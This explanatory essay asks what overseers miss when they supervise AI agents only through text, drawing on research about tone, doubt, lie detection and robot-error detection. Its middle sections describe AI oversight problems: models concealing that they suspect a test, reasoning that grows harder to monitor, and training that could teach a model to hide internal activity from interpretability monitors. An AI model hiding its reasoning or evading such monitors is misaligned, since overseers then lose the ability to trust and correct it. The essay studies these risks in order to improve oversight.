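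These results suggest that people reading an overseer's typed messages lose more by not hearing the voice than by not seeing the face. A microphone might therefore convey more of Ruth's mood than a camera would. Kraus's experiments don't show whether voices reveal deceit, because nobody in them had a reason to lie.

### Given time, do people adapt?

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Joseph Walther proposed a more optimistic account of text, called social information processing theory. It assumes that people want to understand each other in any medium and adapt to what it allows. Someone who can't smile or sigh will use word choice, punctuation, timing and explicit remarks instead. Each message carries less social information than a turn in a face-to-face conversation, so people need more messages and more time, but they can eventually understand each other about as well. If the theory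 is right, people lose less by communicating through text than a single exchange between strangers would suggest.

Epley and Kruger acknowledge a 1993 study by Walther in which impressions formed through a computer came to resemble those formed face to face. But they suspect that false expectations would be more stubborn, because people treat others according to their expectations and so help to confirm them.

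More recent support comes from *"I get u". People correctly interpret the tone of text messages and emails* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025), which looked at everyday messages between people who already knew each other. Readers correctly interpreted whether the emotion was positive or negative, which Pollmann and Roos take as evidence that people successfully adapt how they write. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that e-mail readers do little better than guess, but the tasks were different, and telling a happy message from an unhappy one is easier than spotting sarcasm or judging how angry someone is. A reader could correctly take "Fine, go ahead" as positive and still miss the writer's reservation.

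Writers' substitutes for tone work unevenly. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Dominic Thompson and Ruth Filik suggesting that an emoticon can mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words. But Sederlund, Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *I Know What You Mean Even If You Don't*, found that senders and receivers both overestimated how well they understood each other's emoji, the receivers more so. In experiments reported in *Do You Get What I Mean?!?*, readers of work e-mails took repeated punctuation as a sign of a character flaw in the writer, although people in a pilot survey had said that it conveys something about the situation.

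Walther's theory would predict that Ruth gets better at writing to an agent over several months, provided she can see how it interprets her messages. That is a big condition, because if the agent deletes a draft she wanted to keep, she learns that her hint failed only when she notices the draft is gone. If she doesn't look for it until next year, she may conclude in the meantime that hinting works.

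### "Fine, go ahead"

Suppose the agent asks to delete the eleven drafts, and Ruth, unhappy but busy, sighs and types "fine, go ahead". Owen would have heard the sigh, but the agent receives only the typed permission. Her reluctance doesn't reach the agent, and Ruth loses the chance to notice that it didn't. Because she heard her own sigh, she may assume the agent will be careful with anything recent. If she had known how her message would look, she could have added "but keep anything from this year".

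The second loss is an inference from studies of human readers, and it could be wrong in Ruth's case. The students in the sarcasm experiment were trying to convey a tone, but Ruth may have shown her reluctance without meaning to. If so, she has no false belief about whether it came across. She may also expect less of a machine than of a person.

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested what people expect of a chatbot. They showed 327 students at German-speaking universities short scenarios in which someone talks to ChatGPT. In one, Hannah asks how long the canteen will be open, is told another 30 minutes, and finds the doors locked. She then tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The line was recorded in a neutral tone, and the chatbot had no way of knowing that the doors were locked.

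When the events implied sarcasm, people predicted in 36% of answers that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1% when the same words were sincere. The remaining answers were divided between "maybe" and "no". In only 18% of answers did people predict a reply that fitted the sarcasm, such as an apology. Petrasch and Jucks did not include a human listener for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a chatbot to infer unstated meaning more or less than they trust a colleague. Still, in a substantial minority of answers, people expected the chatbot to pick up a meaning that only they had the information to see.

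Petrasch and Jucks measured people's expectations, which may be too high or too low for a given model. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and might read tone better than a stranger does, but only if the text contains some sign of it. If Ruth types "fine, go ahead" both when she is content and when she isn't, no reader can tell how she feels from that message alone. The agent would need other evidence, such as that she answered its last three requests with "yes please!" or took four minutes to reply to this one.

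So a model that scores well on detecting sarcasm may still fail to recognize reluctant consent. A more useful test would use approvals from people who had privately recorded how willing they were. Researchers would give a model the whole conversation for each approval and check whether it asked a question before acting on the reluctant ones. They would also have to count unnecessary questions, since a model could catch every reluctant approval by questioning all of them.

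## Do faces and voices reveal doubt or deceit better than a transcript?

Ruth's sigh never reached the agent, but she also has to learn things from the agent. An overseer wants to know when whoever is doing the work is unsure or hiding something. People who are unsure often want others to know it, while liars try to look truthful, so faces and voices might reveal doubt but not deceit.

### Signs of doubt

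In a 1993 paper, the psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark described asking people 40 factual questions aloud. Participants then rated how sure they were that they would recognize each correct answer (their "feeling of knowing") and took a multiple-choice test. The weaker the feeling, the longer people took to answer, and the more often they said "uh" or "um" or ended on a rising note. But when people said "I don't know", the quickest responses came with the weakest feeling of knowing. A pause seems to mean that someone is searching their memory. It suggests doubt if they then give an answer, but if they then say "I don't know", it suggests that they almost remembered.

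In *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003) repeated the experiment with a camera. Twenty students and colleagues at Tilburg University answered questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*, while the researchers noted smiles, eyebrow movements, glances away and odd expressions as well as sounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, speakers' feeling of knowing averaged 5.2 for delayed answers and 6.5 for immediate ones. It averaged 5.2 for answers with an odd expression and 6.4 for those without one. The more of these signs an answer had, the less sure the speaker tended to be.

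The feeling of knowing was a fair guide to knowledge, averaging 6.6 for correct answers and 5.3 for wrong ones. But 5.3 is still well above the middle of the scale, so people often felt fairly sure of wrong answers. Hesitation can reveal only the doubts a speaker has. If Owen is certain that Ruth wants the old drafts gone, he will delete them without pausing.

Listeners make good use of these signs. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played recorded responses to people who rated how much each speaker seemed to know. Slow answers and rising intonation lowered the ratings, while a slow "I don't know" raised them. They then edited recordings so that responses came after either one second or five. Listeners rated the slower answers lower, which shows that the delay itself affected their judgement. An "um" or "uh" in the gap lowered the ratings further than silence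 did.

Swerts and colleagues also compared the voice with the face by playing 60 of their recorded responses to 120 students, who rated each speaker's certainty from 1 to 7. Students who had both sound and picture rated the sure speakers 2.7 points higher than the unsure ones. The gap was 2.2 points with sound alone and 1.5 with a silent picture. The voice was therefore more informative than the face, but seeing the face as well made the difference in certainty clearer.

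Everyday doubts are probably harder to spot than these results suggest, because the researchers picked each speaker's most and least certain responses. Students watching the silent video could also see how long a speaker waited before talking, so part of the 1.5 points attributed to the face may have come from timing.

None of these listeners had a transcript for comparison. A transcript loses timing and intonation, but it can keep an "uh" and the choice of words. One of the Tilburg speakers, asked who had illustrated a famous Dutch children's book, paused and said, "Isn't that Annie M.G. Schmidt?" The answer was wrong, and a reader could have guessed the speaker's doubt from the wording. The experiments show that voices convey doubt, but they don't measure how much of it a careful transcript would lose.

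Some of these signs may be deliberate. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers use "uh" and "um" to signal a delay in their own speech. Smith and Clark thought speakers showed doubt to avoid implying that they were certain, and to look less foolish if they turned out to be wrong. The delay itself is more like a symptom, because searching one's memory takes time whether or not anyone is listening. An overseer should generally trust symptoms more, since a person can leave out an "um" more easily than they can search their memory faster.

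### Signs of deceit

In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed that liars can't suppress everything that might expose them, and that hidden feelings "leak" out through the body. They expected the face to leak least, because other people watch and react to faces but hardly ever to feet, which gives liars more practice and motive to control their faces.

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training in lie detection, no equipment such as a polygraph and no chance to replay the statements. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. The most accurate of the 292 groups that sorted statements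 into lies and truths was right 73% of the time.

Judgments this inaccurate would be a poor way to flag deceptive reports. Suppose Ruth judged an agent's reports as accurately as these people judged strangers, and 5 of every 100 reports were deceptive. She would catch about two of the five and wrongly suspect 37 of the 95 honest ones.

Bond and DePaulo also found, in ten comparisons within the same studies, that people who watched a silent video were worse at detecting lies than people who read a transcript. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the standards of social psychology. Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone, and sound with picture. Judges who saw only a face or only a body did no better than chance, although Ekman and Friesen had expected the body to be more revealing.

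One objection is that most of the liars in these studies had little at stake, and so little feeling to show. In *Video killed the radio star?*, Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014) studied high-stakes lies using 20 televised pleas for the return of a missing relative, half of them made by people who had killed that relative. They gave the pleas to 231 students in one of four forms.

| What students received | Honest pleas judged correctly | Deceptive pleas judged correctly | Overall |
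|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 63% | 45% | 54% |
| Sound | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Silent video | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| Sound and video | 52% | 51% | 51% |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance. But students with transcripts did believe more of the pleas, so they recognized more of the honest ones and missed more of the lies. That would matter to an overseer, because a missed deception may do far more harm than a needless check. In the few comparisons that Bond and DePaulo found, though, people believed transcripts less often than sound with video, so it isn't clear that reading makes people more trusting. The pleas were also very short, averaging 17 seconds.

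Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, used longer statements, averaging about a minute and a half, in which people described a bad experience that was either real or invented. Whether the 246 participants watched, listened to or read the statements made no significant difference to how well they judged them. The researchers had expected participants to do worst with video, because the picture would distract them from the words. Some earlier studies they review found an advantage for sound alone, while others found no difference.

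In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond attribute these poor results mainly to how alike liars and truth-tellers behave. They conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, though this is a popular explanation. Across 153 samples, eye contact was only weakly related to whether judges thought someone was lying, despite what people say about it in surveys. The behaviour that made speakers seem deceptive overlapped substantially with the behaviour that accompanied real lies. If Hartwig and Bond are right, neither a better camera nor training in reading faces would help overseers much.

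In the same analysis, judges were most likely to think people were lying when those people seemed incompetent or ambivalent. An honest worker who hesitates over a difficult decision can seem both, so Ruth might take Owen's uncertainty for evasiveness. Nervousness can also be mistaken for dishonesty. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on silent video, and they argue that this happens whether or not the person is lying.

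What people say may reveal deceit better than how they look. Bogaard and colleagues cite research in which liars gave fewer details and contradicted themselves more often, and methods based on such features were right about 70% of the time. A transcript preserves these features. They may be less useful for judging AI, though, because a language model can produce plenty of consistent detail. Checking the facts is more reliable, but the judges in these experiments could not do that. If an agent reports that it merged some duplicates, Ruth can open the folder and look for the drafts.

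So Ruth loses something by not hearing a worker's doubt, but probably little by not seeing a liar's face, because someone in the same room would also have had trouble spotting the lie.

### When an AI pauses

A pause from a language model doesn't mean the same thing as a pause from a person. It may last longer because the servers are busy, the user has chosen a setting that allows more reasoning, or the agent is waiting for another program. These causes have little to do with whether the agent understood "old stuff". A voice assistant can say "um", but only because its developers designed it to sound human or because it learned to from recordings.

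Swerts and colleagues hoped their findings would help designers build animated characters that look unsure when a system is unsure. That could be helpful, since people read such signs with little effort. But designers would first need a way to measure the system's uncertainty, perhaps from a model's stated confidence, its written reasoning, or its internal activity. Without such a measure, the character's expressions wouldn't reflect how unsure the system was, and a system that looked confident while guessing would be worse than one with no face.

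### Admitting ignorance

The simplest way for an AI to show doubt is to put it into words, by saying "I don't know" or giving a probability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. Its benchmark, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a "hallucination rate" as

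wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had rates of only 4%.

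Such a wide range suggests that how often a model guesses depends partly on how developers train and configure it. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model could get a rate of zero by declining every question. Older figures are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

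A wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model should have kept quiet. On the net score, a right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining costs nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right can therefore expect to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

by answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. Even a model that knew its own chances perfectly would answer when it was 60% sure, and would be wrong on 40% of those questions.

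People guess a lot too. The speakers in Tilburg gave 129 wrong answers and declined to answer 96 times, so their rate by the same formula would be 57%, about the same as Fable's. Their questions were much easier, and the researchers encouraged guessing with a small prize for the most correct answers. But many of the speakers' guesses sounded uncertain. A model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones unless it adds a warning, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure how often it does.

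A stated probability would be more useful to an overseer than "I'm not sure" if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers a model calls 60% likely are right. A model's stated confidence may reflect something real about its internal state. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists research from October 2025 that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But training can change the confidence a model expresses without changing what it knows. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model will probably learn to sound sure.

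Doubting a fact is also different from doubting what an instruction means. An agent might decline to name the author of an obscure book and still delete Ruth's drafts without asking, because it never considered that "old" could mean anything else.

### Reasoning on the page

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent tidying Ruth's folder might write, "The user may only mean duplicates, but these drafts are over a year old, so I'll include them." Reading this would be a little like hearing Owen mutter to himself. Ruth would learn more from it than from a pause, because she would see what the doubt was about.

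The chain of thought is useful as evidence partly because a model may need it. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing down the steps, those steps must contain some of the real work, much as a person needs some time to search their memory. The chain of thought becomes weaker evidence as models get better at solving problems without it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

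Doubt expressed in the chain of thought is therefore still worth acting on, but its absence is weak evidence that the agent had none. The agent may have settled on a meaning of "old stuff" before it wrote anything. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about the reasons agents give also applies to the chain of thought, because a model produces that text too. If developers penalize unwelcome remarks in it, the model may stop making them but behave as before.

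### Reading internal activity

Developers can also look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out so far. Activations are the nearest thing an AI has to an involuntary sign, because the model doesn't produce them for a reader. However, people can't read them without some form of translation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't require the description to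 be true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions pointed to cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that had been deliberately made to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents without it. This evidence is relevant to deceit as well as doubt because it can reveal a difference between what a model has worked out and what it writes, which is evidence that people trying to detect lies in other people don't have.

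The translations can be wrong, however, because the language model that writes them can produce a plausible sentence that misstates what an activation means. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe similar problems with another tool, which picks out the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Noisy data had been corrupting the tool's readings. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the sources of poor readings and filtering out spurious words. It performed better in their tests, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

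According to Lindsey's account from December 2026, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. But the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are better suited to helping investigators decide where to look than to clearing a model of suspicion.

The value of readings of a model's internal activity may also depend on how developers use them. Ekman and Friesen thought that people control their faces best because others react to them. That prediction did poorly with human liars, but the reasoning may fit AI better, since training directly changes whatever it rewards or penalizes. Developers who trained a model to produce harmless-looking readings might teach it to hide its activity from the translator, and the readings could then no longer be trusted.

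Ruth can't see any of this when she uses a commercial agent, because the company that runs the model holds the activations. She would benefit only if the company turned a reading of them into something she could notice in time. For example, the agent could stop before deleting the drafts and tell her it had found two plausible meanings of "old stuff". That would serve the same purpose as Owen's hesitation, provided the model had represented both meanings.

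## How do people react when a robot makes a mistake?

Ruth's agent could use her wince only if a camera recorded it and a program recognized it as a reaction to a mistake. Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for at least a decade, because a robot often can't detect that it has failed, but the person beside it can. They call people's reactions "social signals", which include both symptoms, such as a gasp, and deliberate signals, such as saying "not there".

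### A coffee robot in a corridor

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks and left it to run by itself. Passers-by who agreed to be filmed ordered on a touch screen, then watched the arm load a capsule, place a cup, press the button and deliver the drink. The researchers programmed occasional errors, such as leaving out the capsule, and the arm also made unplanned ones. Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions, 26 of them alone and 13 in groups, and experienced 43 errors.

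People reacted to 98% of the errors, and for 58% someone also volunteered information, such as what had gone wrong or why. Once, the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motions of loading it, and brewed plain water. The customer said "Oh no" when the capsule fell, and later pointed out that the machine wouldn't brew coffee without one. The robot failed to recover immediately from 22 errors, and 14 of these drew further reactions as the consequences unfolded.

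The table shows how often some of the reactions accompanied an error, and how often people did the same things at other times.

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Gesturing with the hands | 30% | 38% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
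| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Shaking the head | 9% | 3% |
| Filming the robot | 7% | 44% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns cover different lengths of time. An interaction lasted more than five minutes on average, which gave people plenty of time to smile at least once, while a first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds. A smile was therefore probably more likely just after an error than at any other moment. But a robot that detects a smile still has to infer the cause, and people also smiled at the robot's successes, their friends, passers-by and their phones. Grimacing, freezing and helping were better evidence because they occurred only with errors, but most errors produced no grimace, and freezing was even rarer.

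Stiber and colleagues call the reactions "noisy" because many were hard to interpret or had nothing to do with the problem at hand. Some people reacted to things the robot did by design, such as gripping the cups tightly, as if they were mistakes. What counts as noise also depends on what the reactions are used for. A thumbs up doesn't help find an error, but it may show what a customer likes.

The 98% figure also needs some caution, because the researchers went through the recordings knowing when each error had happened and looked for a reaction to it. The average reaction came 19 seconds after the error first became noticeable, and in that time a person may smile for some other reason. A detector has a harder task because it must pick out reactions without knowing when the errors happened.

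### From a face to an alarm

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, built a simple error detector. They asked 23 people to teach a robot arm to unpack two boxes of pasta. The arm did not actually learn from them, and the researchers had programmed it to drop the second box.

Two cameras filmed each person's face. Three times a second, software measured 17 "action units", movements of particular facial muscles such as those that lower the brow. Two people marked when each reaction in the recordings began and ended. A small neural network, the classifier, learned from these examples to turn the 17 measurements into a score between 0 (no sign of an error) and 1 (a confident detection). Other detectors also use the angle of the head, the pitch and loudness of the voice, or the words spoken.

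A score for a single moment is unreliable, because a twitch can resemble a wince. The detector therefore adds up the latest 11 scores, a window of 3.67 seconds, and raises an alarm when

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₁ ≥ 6.

The detector's threshold is 6. Lowering it to 3 would catch fainter and briefer reactions, but more twitches would set off the detector. Raising it to 9 would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Reducing both false alarms and missed errors requires a classifier that is better at distinguishing reactions to errors from other facial movements.

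When the researchers tested the detector on people it had not learned from, it caught every dropped box, typically about three seconds after the drop, and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. They also tested it on five new people who watched the arm sort pipes into bins. It missed about a quarter of the errors and took about six seconds to detect the others, with slightly fewer false alarms.

The figures for the pasta boxes leave out four of the 23 people. Two showed no visible reaction to the dropped box, although they later said they had seen it, and the detector missed both errors. The other two reacted whenever the robot picked something up, and each set off two false alarms. Among the remaining 19, every false alarm came from a reaction to something else the robot did, such as putting an object in the right place. People could look much the same when the arm placed a pipe correctly as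 when it knocked into the bin.

### Tests on unfamiliar people

To be useful, a model that detects robot errors from people's behaviour has to work on people who weren't in its training data. The ERR@HRI competitions test models this way. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) supplied data from 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both using language models. Tasks included detecting when the machine departed from its design, for instance by interrupting or not replying, and when the user cut in to correct it. The organizers' baseline model, which teams had to beat, used three-second windows of facial movements, head position, voice and transcribed speech.

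In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 240 conversations in which a robot discussed recipes with 40 people. The script made it interrupt, say too much or too little, or make irrelevant comments. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers therefore knew which mistakes people had noticed, whereas most earlier studies had assumed this or relied on outside judges.

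People can also react to failures that don't affect them. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 25 people watching short videos in which a person or a robot failed, or in which nothing went wrong. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below, while an ordinary camera filmed them from the front. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam recordings of people watching similar videos online. Some clips stopped before the outcome, and the task for models was to detect from viewers' faces whether the viewers expected a bad ending.

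Some results below are AUC scores. An AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen example with an error higher than a randomly chosen example without one, so guessing gives 0.50.

| What the model had to detect in unfamiliar people | Result | Without any skill |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine's own design (Cao and colleagues) | AUC 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Users cutting in to correct the machine (Cao and colleagues) | AUC 0.70 | 0.50 |
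| Mistakes that users marked with a button (Janssens and colleagues) | AUC 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Reactions to failure videos, neckband cameras (Parreira and colleagues) | 65.8% correct | About 58% |
| Reactions to failure videos, ordinary camera (Parreira and colleagues) | 60.6% correct | About 58% |
| Reactions to failure videos, webcams (*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*) | 50.4% correct, with both kinds of video weighted equally | 50% |
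| Expecting a bad outcome, webcams (*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*) | AUC 0.56 | 0.50 |

A program that always answered "no error" would score 58%, because slightly more than half of the footage showed people's reactions when nothing went wrong. The neckband model looks better when both kinds of footage count equally, scoring 67% against 50% for guessing. The model using the ordinary camera scores 63% on the same measure. Both models used measured facial movements. Models that used the video images directly scored close to chance.

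The competition results are baselines, which two teams beat in 2025, and three teams beat at least one of them in 2026. But the 2025 baselines show what modest AUC scores mean in practice. The model caught 40% of the machine's errors, with 163 false alarms, and 29% of users' corrections, with 97 false alarms. Together with the overall scores that Cao and colleagues report, these figures imply about five false alarms for every machine error it caught and eleven for every correction it caught. Its accuracy on the corrections was 97%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have done equally well, because only about 3% of the windows contained a correction.

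Janssens and colleagues at first suspected that their model was at fault. They tried the same method on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either plainly confused or neutral, and the AUC rose to 0.78. The method could recognize confusion when people showed it clearly.

The researchers then asked 17 people to judge 20 of the recorded exchanges, without sound so that they had the same information as the model. The judges were right 56% of the time, about as often as people are when spotting lies. They recognized only half of the mistakes and agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. Since 14 of the 20 exchanges contained no mistake, a judge who said "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. The judges therefore did no better than the model, though hearing the words and tone of the conversation might have helped them.

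Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. Their experiment may have encouraged participants to hold back reactions. Participants had a button for reporting mistakes, the robot never responded to their expressions, and an irrelevant comment about a recipe did them no harm. The coffee customers had more reason to react because they wanted a drink, and a capsule on the floor is harder to ignore than a strange remark.

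### Asking the person

A detector that is often wrong may still be good enough to decide when to ask a question. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) tested this with 28 people who built a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm. For half of them, the robot responded only when they reported an error. For the others, it also monitored their faces and remarks. If a reaction suggested an error while the arm was moving, or within three seconds of a movement, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said yes, the system temporarily raised its threshold.

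The robot that monitored reactions dealt with every error, although it still detected many of them through people's reports. Reactions accounted for 38.5% of detections in the building task and 53.8% in the packing task. On average, this robot detected errors about two seconds sooner than the one that waited for reports. Some of the gain came from people also reporting errors sooner when the robot asked questions. In the packing task, detections from reactions were no faster than reports from the same group.

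The robot's questions also prompted a correction that one participant had not planned to make. The participant doubted that the robot could fix its error, but said "no" when it asked whether everything was going well, and the robot then corrected the mistake. This resembles the finding that people are less likely to repair a misunderstanding with a partner they believe to be an AI, though here a simple question was enough to start the repair.

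Participants didn't seem to mind unnecessary questions, and some thought the questions made the robot a better teammate. But each person used the robot for less than an hour. If the test conversations in the 2025 competition were of average length, the baseline model would have asked an unnecessary question about once a minute. Someone who had to answer that often all day would probably start saying "yes" without looking, as people do with approval requests.

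### Strangers, groups and repeated mistakes

Detectors are much more accurate when trained on the reactions of the particular person they monitor. After training on 5% of one person's recordings, the neckband model classified the rest with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for people not in its training data. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) reached 93.5% by training a separate model for each of 26 people who talked to a robot that failed three times in a row.

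These figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Both studies drew their training and test examples at random from the same recordings, so a model could be tested on moments almost identical to those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues also labelled everything before the first failure "no error" and everything after it "error", so a model could have told the two apart by any change during the session, such as a participant gradually slumping in the chair.

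Reactions also change when errors repeat. When Liu and colleagues trained their models only on reactions to the first failure and tested them on reactions to later ones, accuracy fell to 74%. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people using a robotic hospital supply cart in a laboratory and a hospital reported less confusion and more frustration as failures repeated. Children in *Calling for Backup* (2026) took longer to respond as a robot kept failing to understand them, and increasingly turned away from it, for instance by looking for the researcher.

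Coffee customers who experienced several robot errors often stepped in to help or lost interest and looked at their phones. Some returning customers reacted when an earlier error did not recur. One said "oh it worked this time", which a detector that had learned only that sudden reactions follow mistakes would have taken as a sign of an error. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026), a newer test of robot error detection, lets a model use a person's earlier sessions when it classifies the current one.

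People also express more in groups. In the coffee study, groups volunteered information about 96% of the errors they saw, while people alone did so for 15%. The overall 58% therefore comes almost entirely from groups, whose members explained the robot's mistakes to each other. Groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes from people alone. Ruth usually works with her agent alone, so she would say much less, but she would be easier to interpret because less of it would be irrelevant.

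Laboratories remove many of these distractions, because participants can't easily wander off, chat to a passer-by or hold up a phone, as the coffee customers often did. In the pasta-box study, even a hand over the face stopped the detector from working, and taking the hand away could set off a false alarm. People can also look uncomfortable with a robot that has done nothing wrong, so *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), the first competition in the series, treated "user awkwardness" and robot mistakes as separate things to detect.

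### Mistakes in plain view

Most of these studies used errors that the person could see or hear, such as a box falling, a pipe going into the wrong bin, or a robot interrupting. People were usually watching or listening at the time, and they knew roughly what the machine was supposed to do. Even under these favourable conditions, systems that detect errors from people's reactions performed poorly on people who weren't in their training data.

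Robot arms are also slow. People took about half a second to react to the dropped pasta box, but in the sorting task they sometimes reacted before the arm had finished making a mistake, because they could see it heading for the wrong place. Ruth gets no such warning from her agent. If she winces at its summary, a detector would have to work out which of its many actions caused the wince.

The coffee robot had a similar problem on a smaller scale. One customer apparently realized something was wrong only when the drink arrived, and said "hmm hot water". A detector that linked the remark to the robot's latest movement would have identified the delivery as the mistake, although the mistake happened earlier. If a defect gives no noticeable sign, there may be no reaction to detect.

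## Can an AI learn from reactions that people do not put into words?

Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for information about someone's judgement taken from behaviour that wasn't meant as a judgement, such as a wince. People can give it without stopping work, which they have to do to give ratings or corrections. An AI that learns from these reactions can combine many of them, so it can tolerate misreading some, provided the errors aren't all biased in the same direction. A robot that treats a wince as an alarm, by contrast, has to read that particular wince correctly.

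### A taxi game played for money

In 2009 the computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method inspired by clicker training for animals, in which a person teaches a program by pressing buttons. Later researchers used the trainer's facial expressions instead of buttons, but they often told people to teach with their expressions, which made the expressions deliberate signals. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to use reactions that people did not intend as signals. They told 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

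The participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for each passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants received their balance in poker chips, which they later exchanged for a gift card, so they earned more when the taxi did. The taxi chose at random which kind of object to head for, and occasionally switched targets on the way.

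In the first of EMPATHIC's two stages, a neural network learns to predict reward from people's reactions. Its training data paired measurements of the observer's facial muscles and head movements with the reward for each game event (+6, −1 or −5). Its input did not include the game itself, so in principle it could be used with other tasks.

In the second stage, an agent uses the network's predictions to work out what the observer wants. The taxi knew the three values but not which object had which value, which leaves six possibilities. After each event, it updated its belief in each possibility *m* according to

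P(*m* | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, *m*) × P(*m*).

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the observer pouts. From the pout, the network estimates a 20% chance that the event was worth +6, 35% that it was worth −1 and 45% that it was worth −5. The taxi multiplies the probability of each possibility where hitting a parked car earns $6 by 0.20, and of each where it costs $5 by 0.45, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. One pout changes them little, but reactions to a few more collisions can make the right possibility clearly more likely than the others. The taxi then drives as if the most likely possibility were true.

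Cui and colleagues tested the network on recordings they had held back from training, and it ranked the objects better than chance. They then tried it live with ten new people. For nine of them, the taxi did better than one driving at random, though random driving is easy to beat. For seven, the taxi ended the game favouring values that lead to the best driving.

Fourteen of the original participants also watched a robot arm sort objects, earning $2 for each can it recycled and losing $1 for anything else it put in the bin. The researchers used the network from the taxi game to score how positive people's faces looked during eight different movements. Averaged across participants, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true order of the movements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. The network's training on the taxi game therefore carried over to a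 different task. However, the test used people whose reactions it had been trained on and averaged their scores, whereas an agent like Ruth's usually has one overseer.

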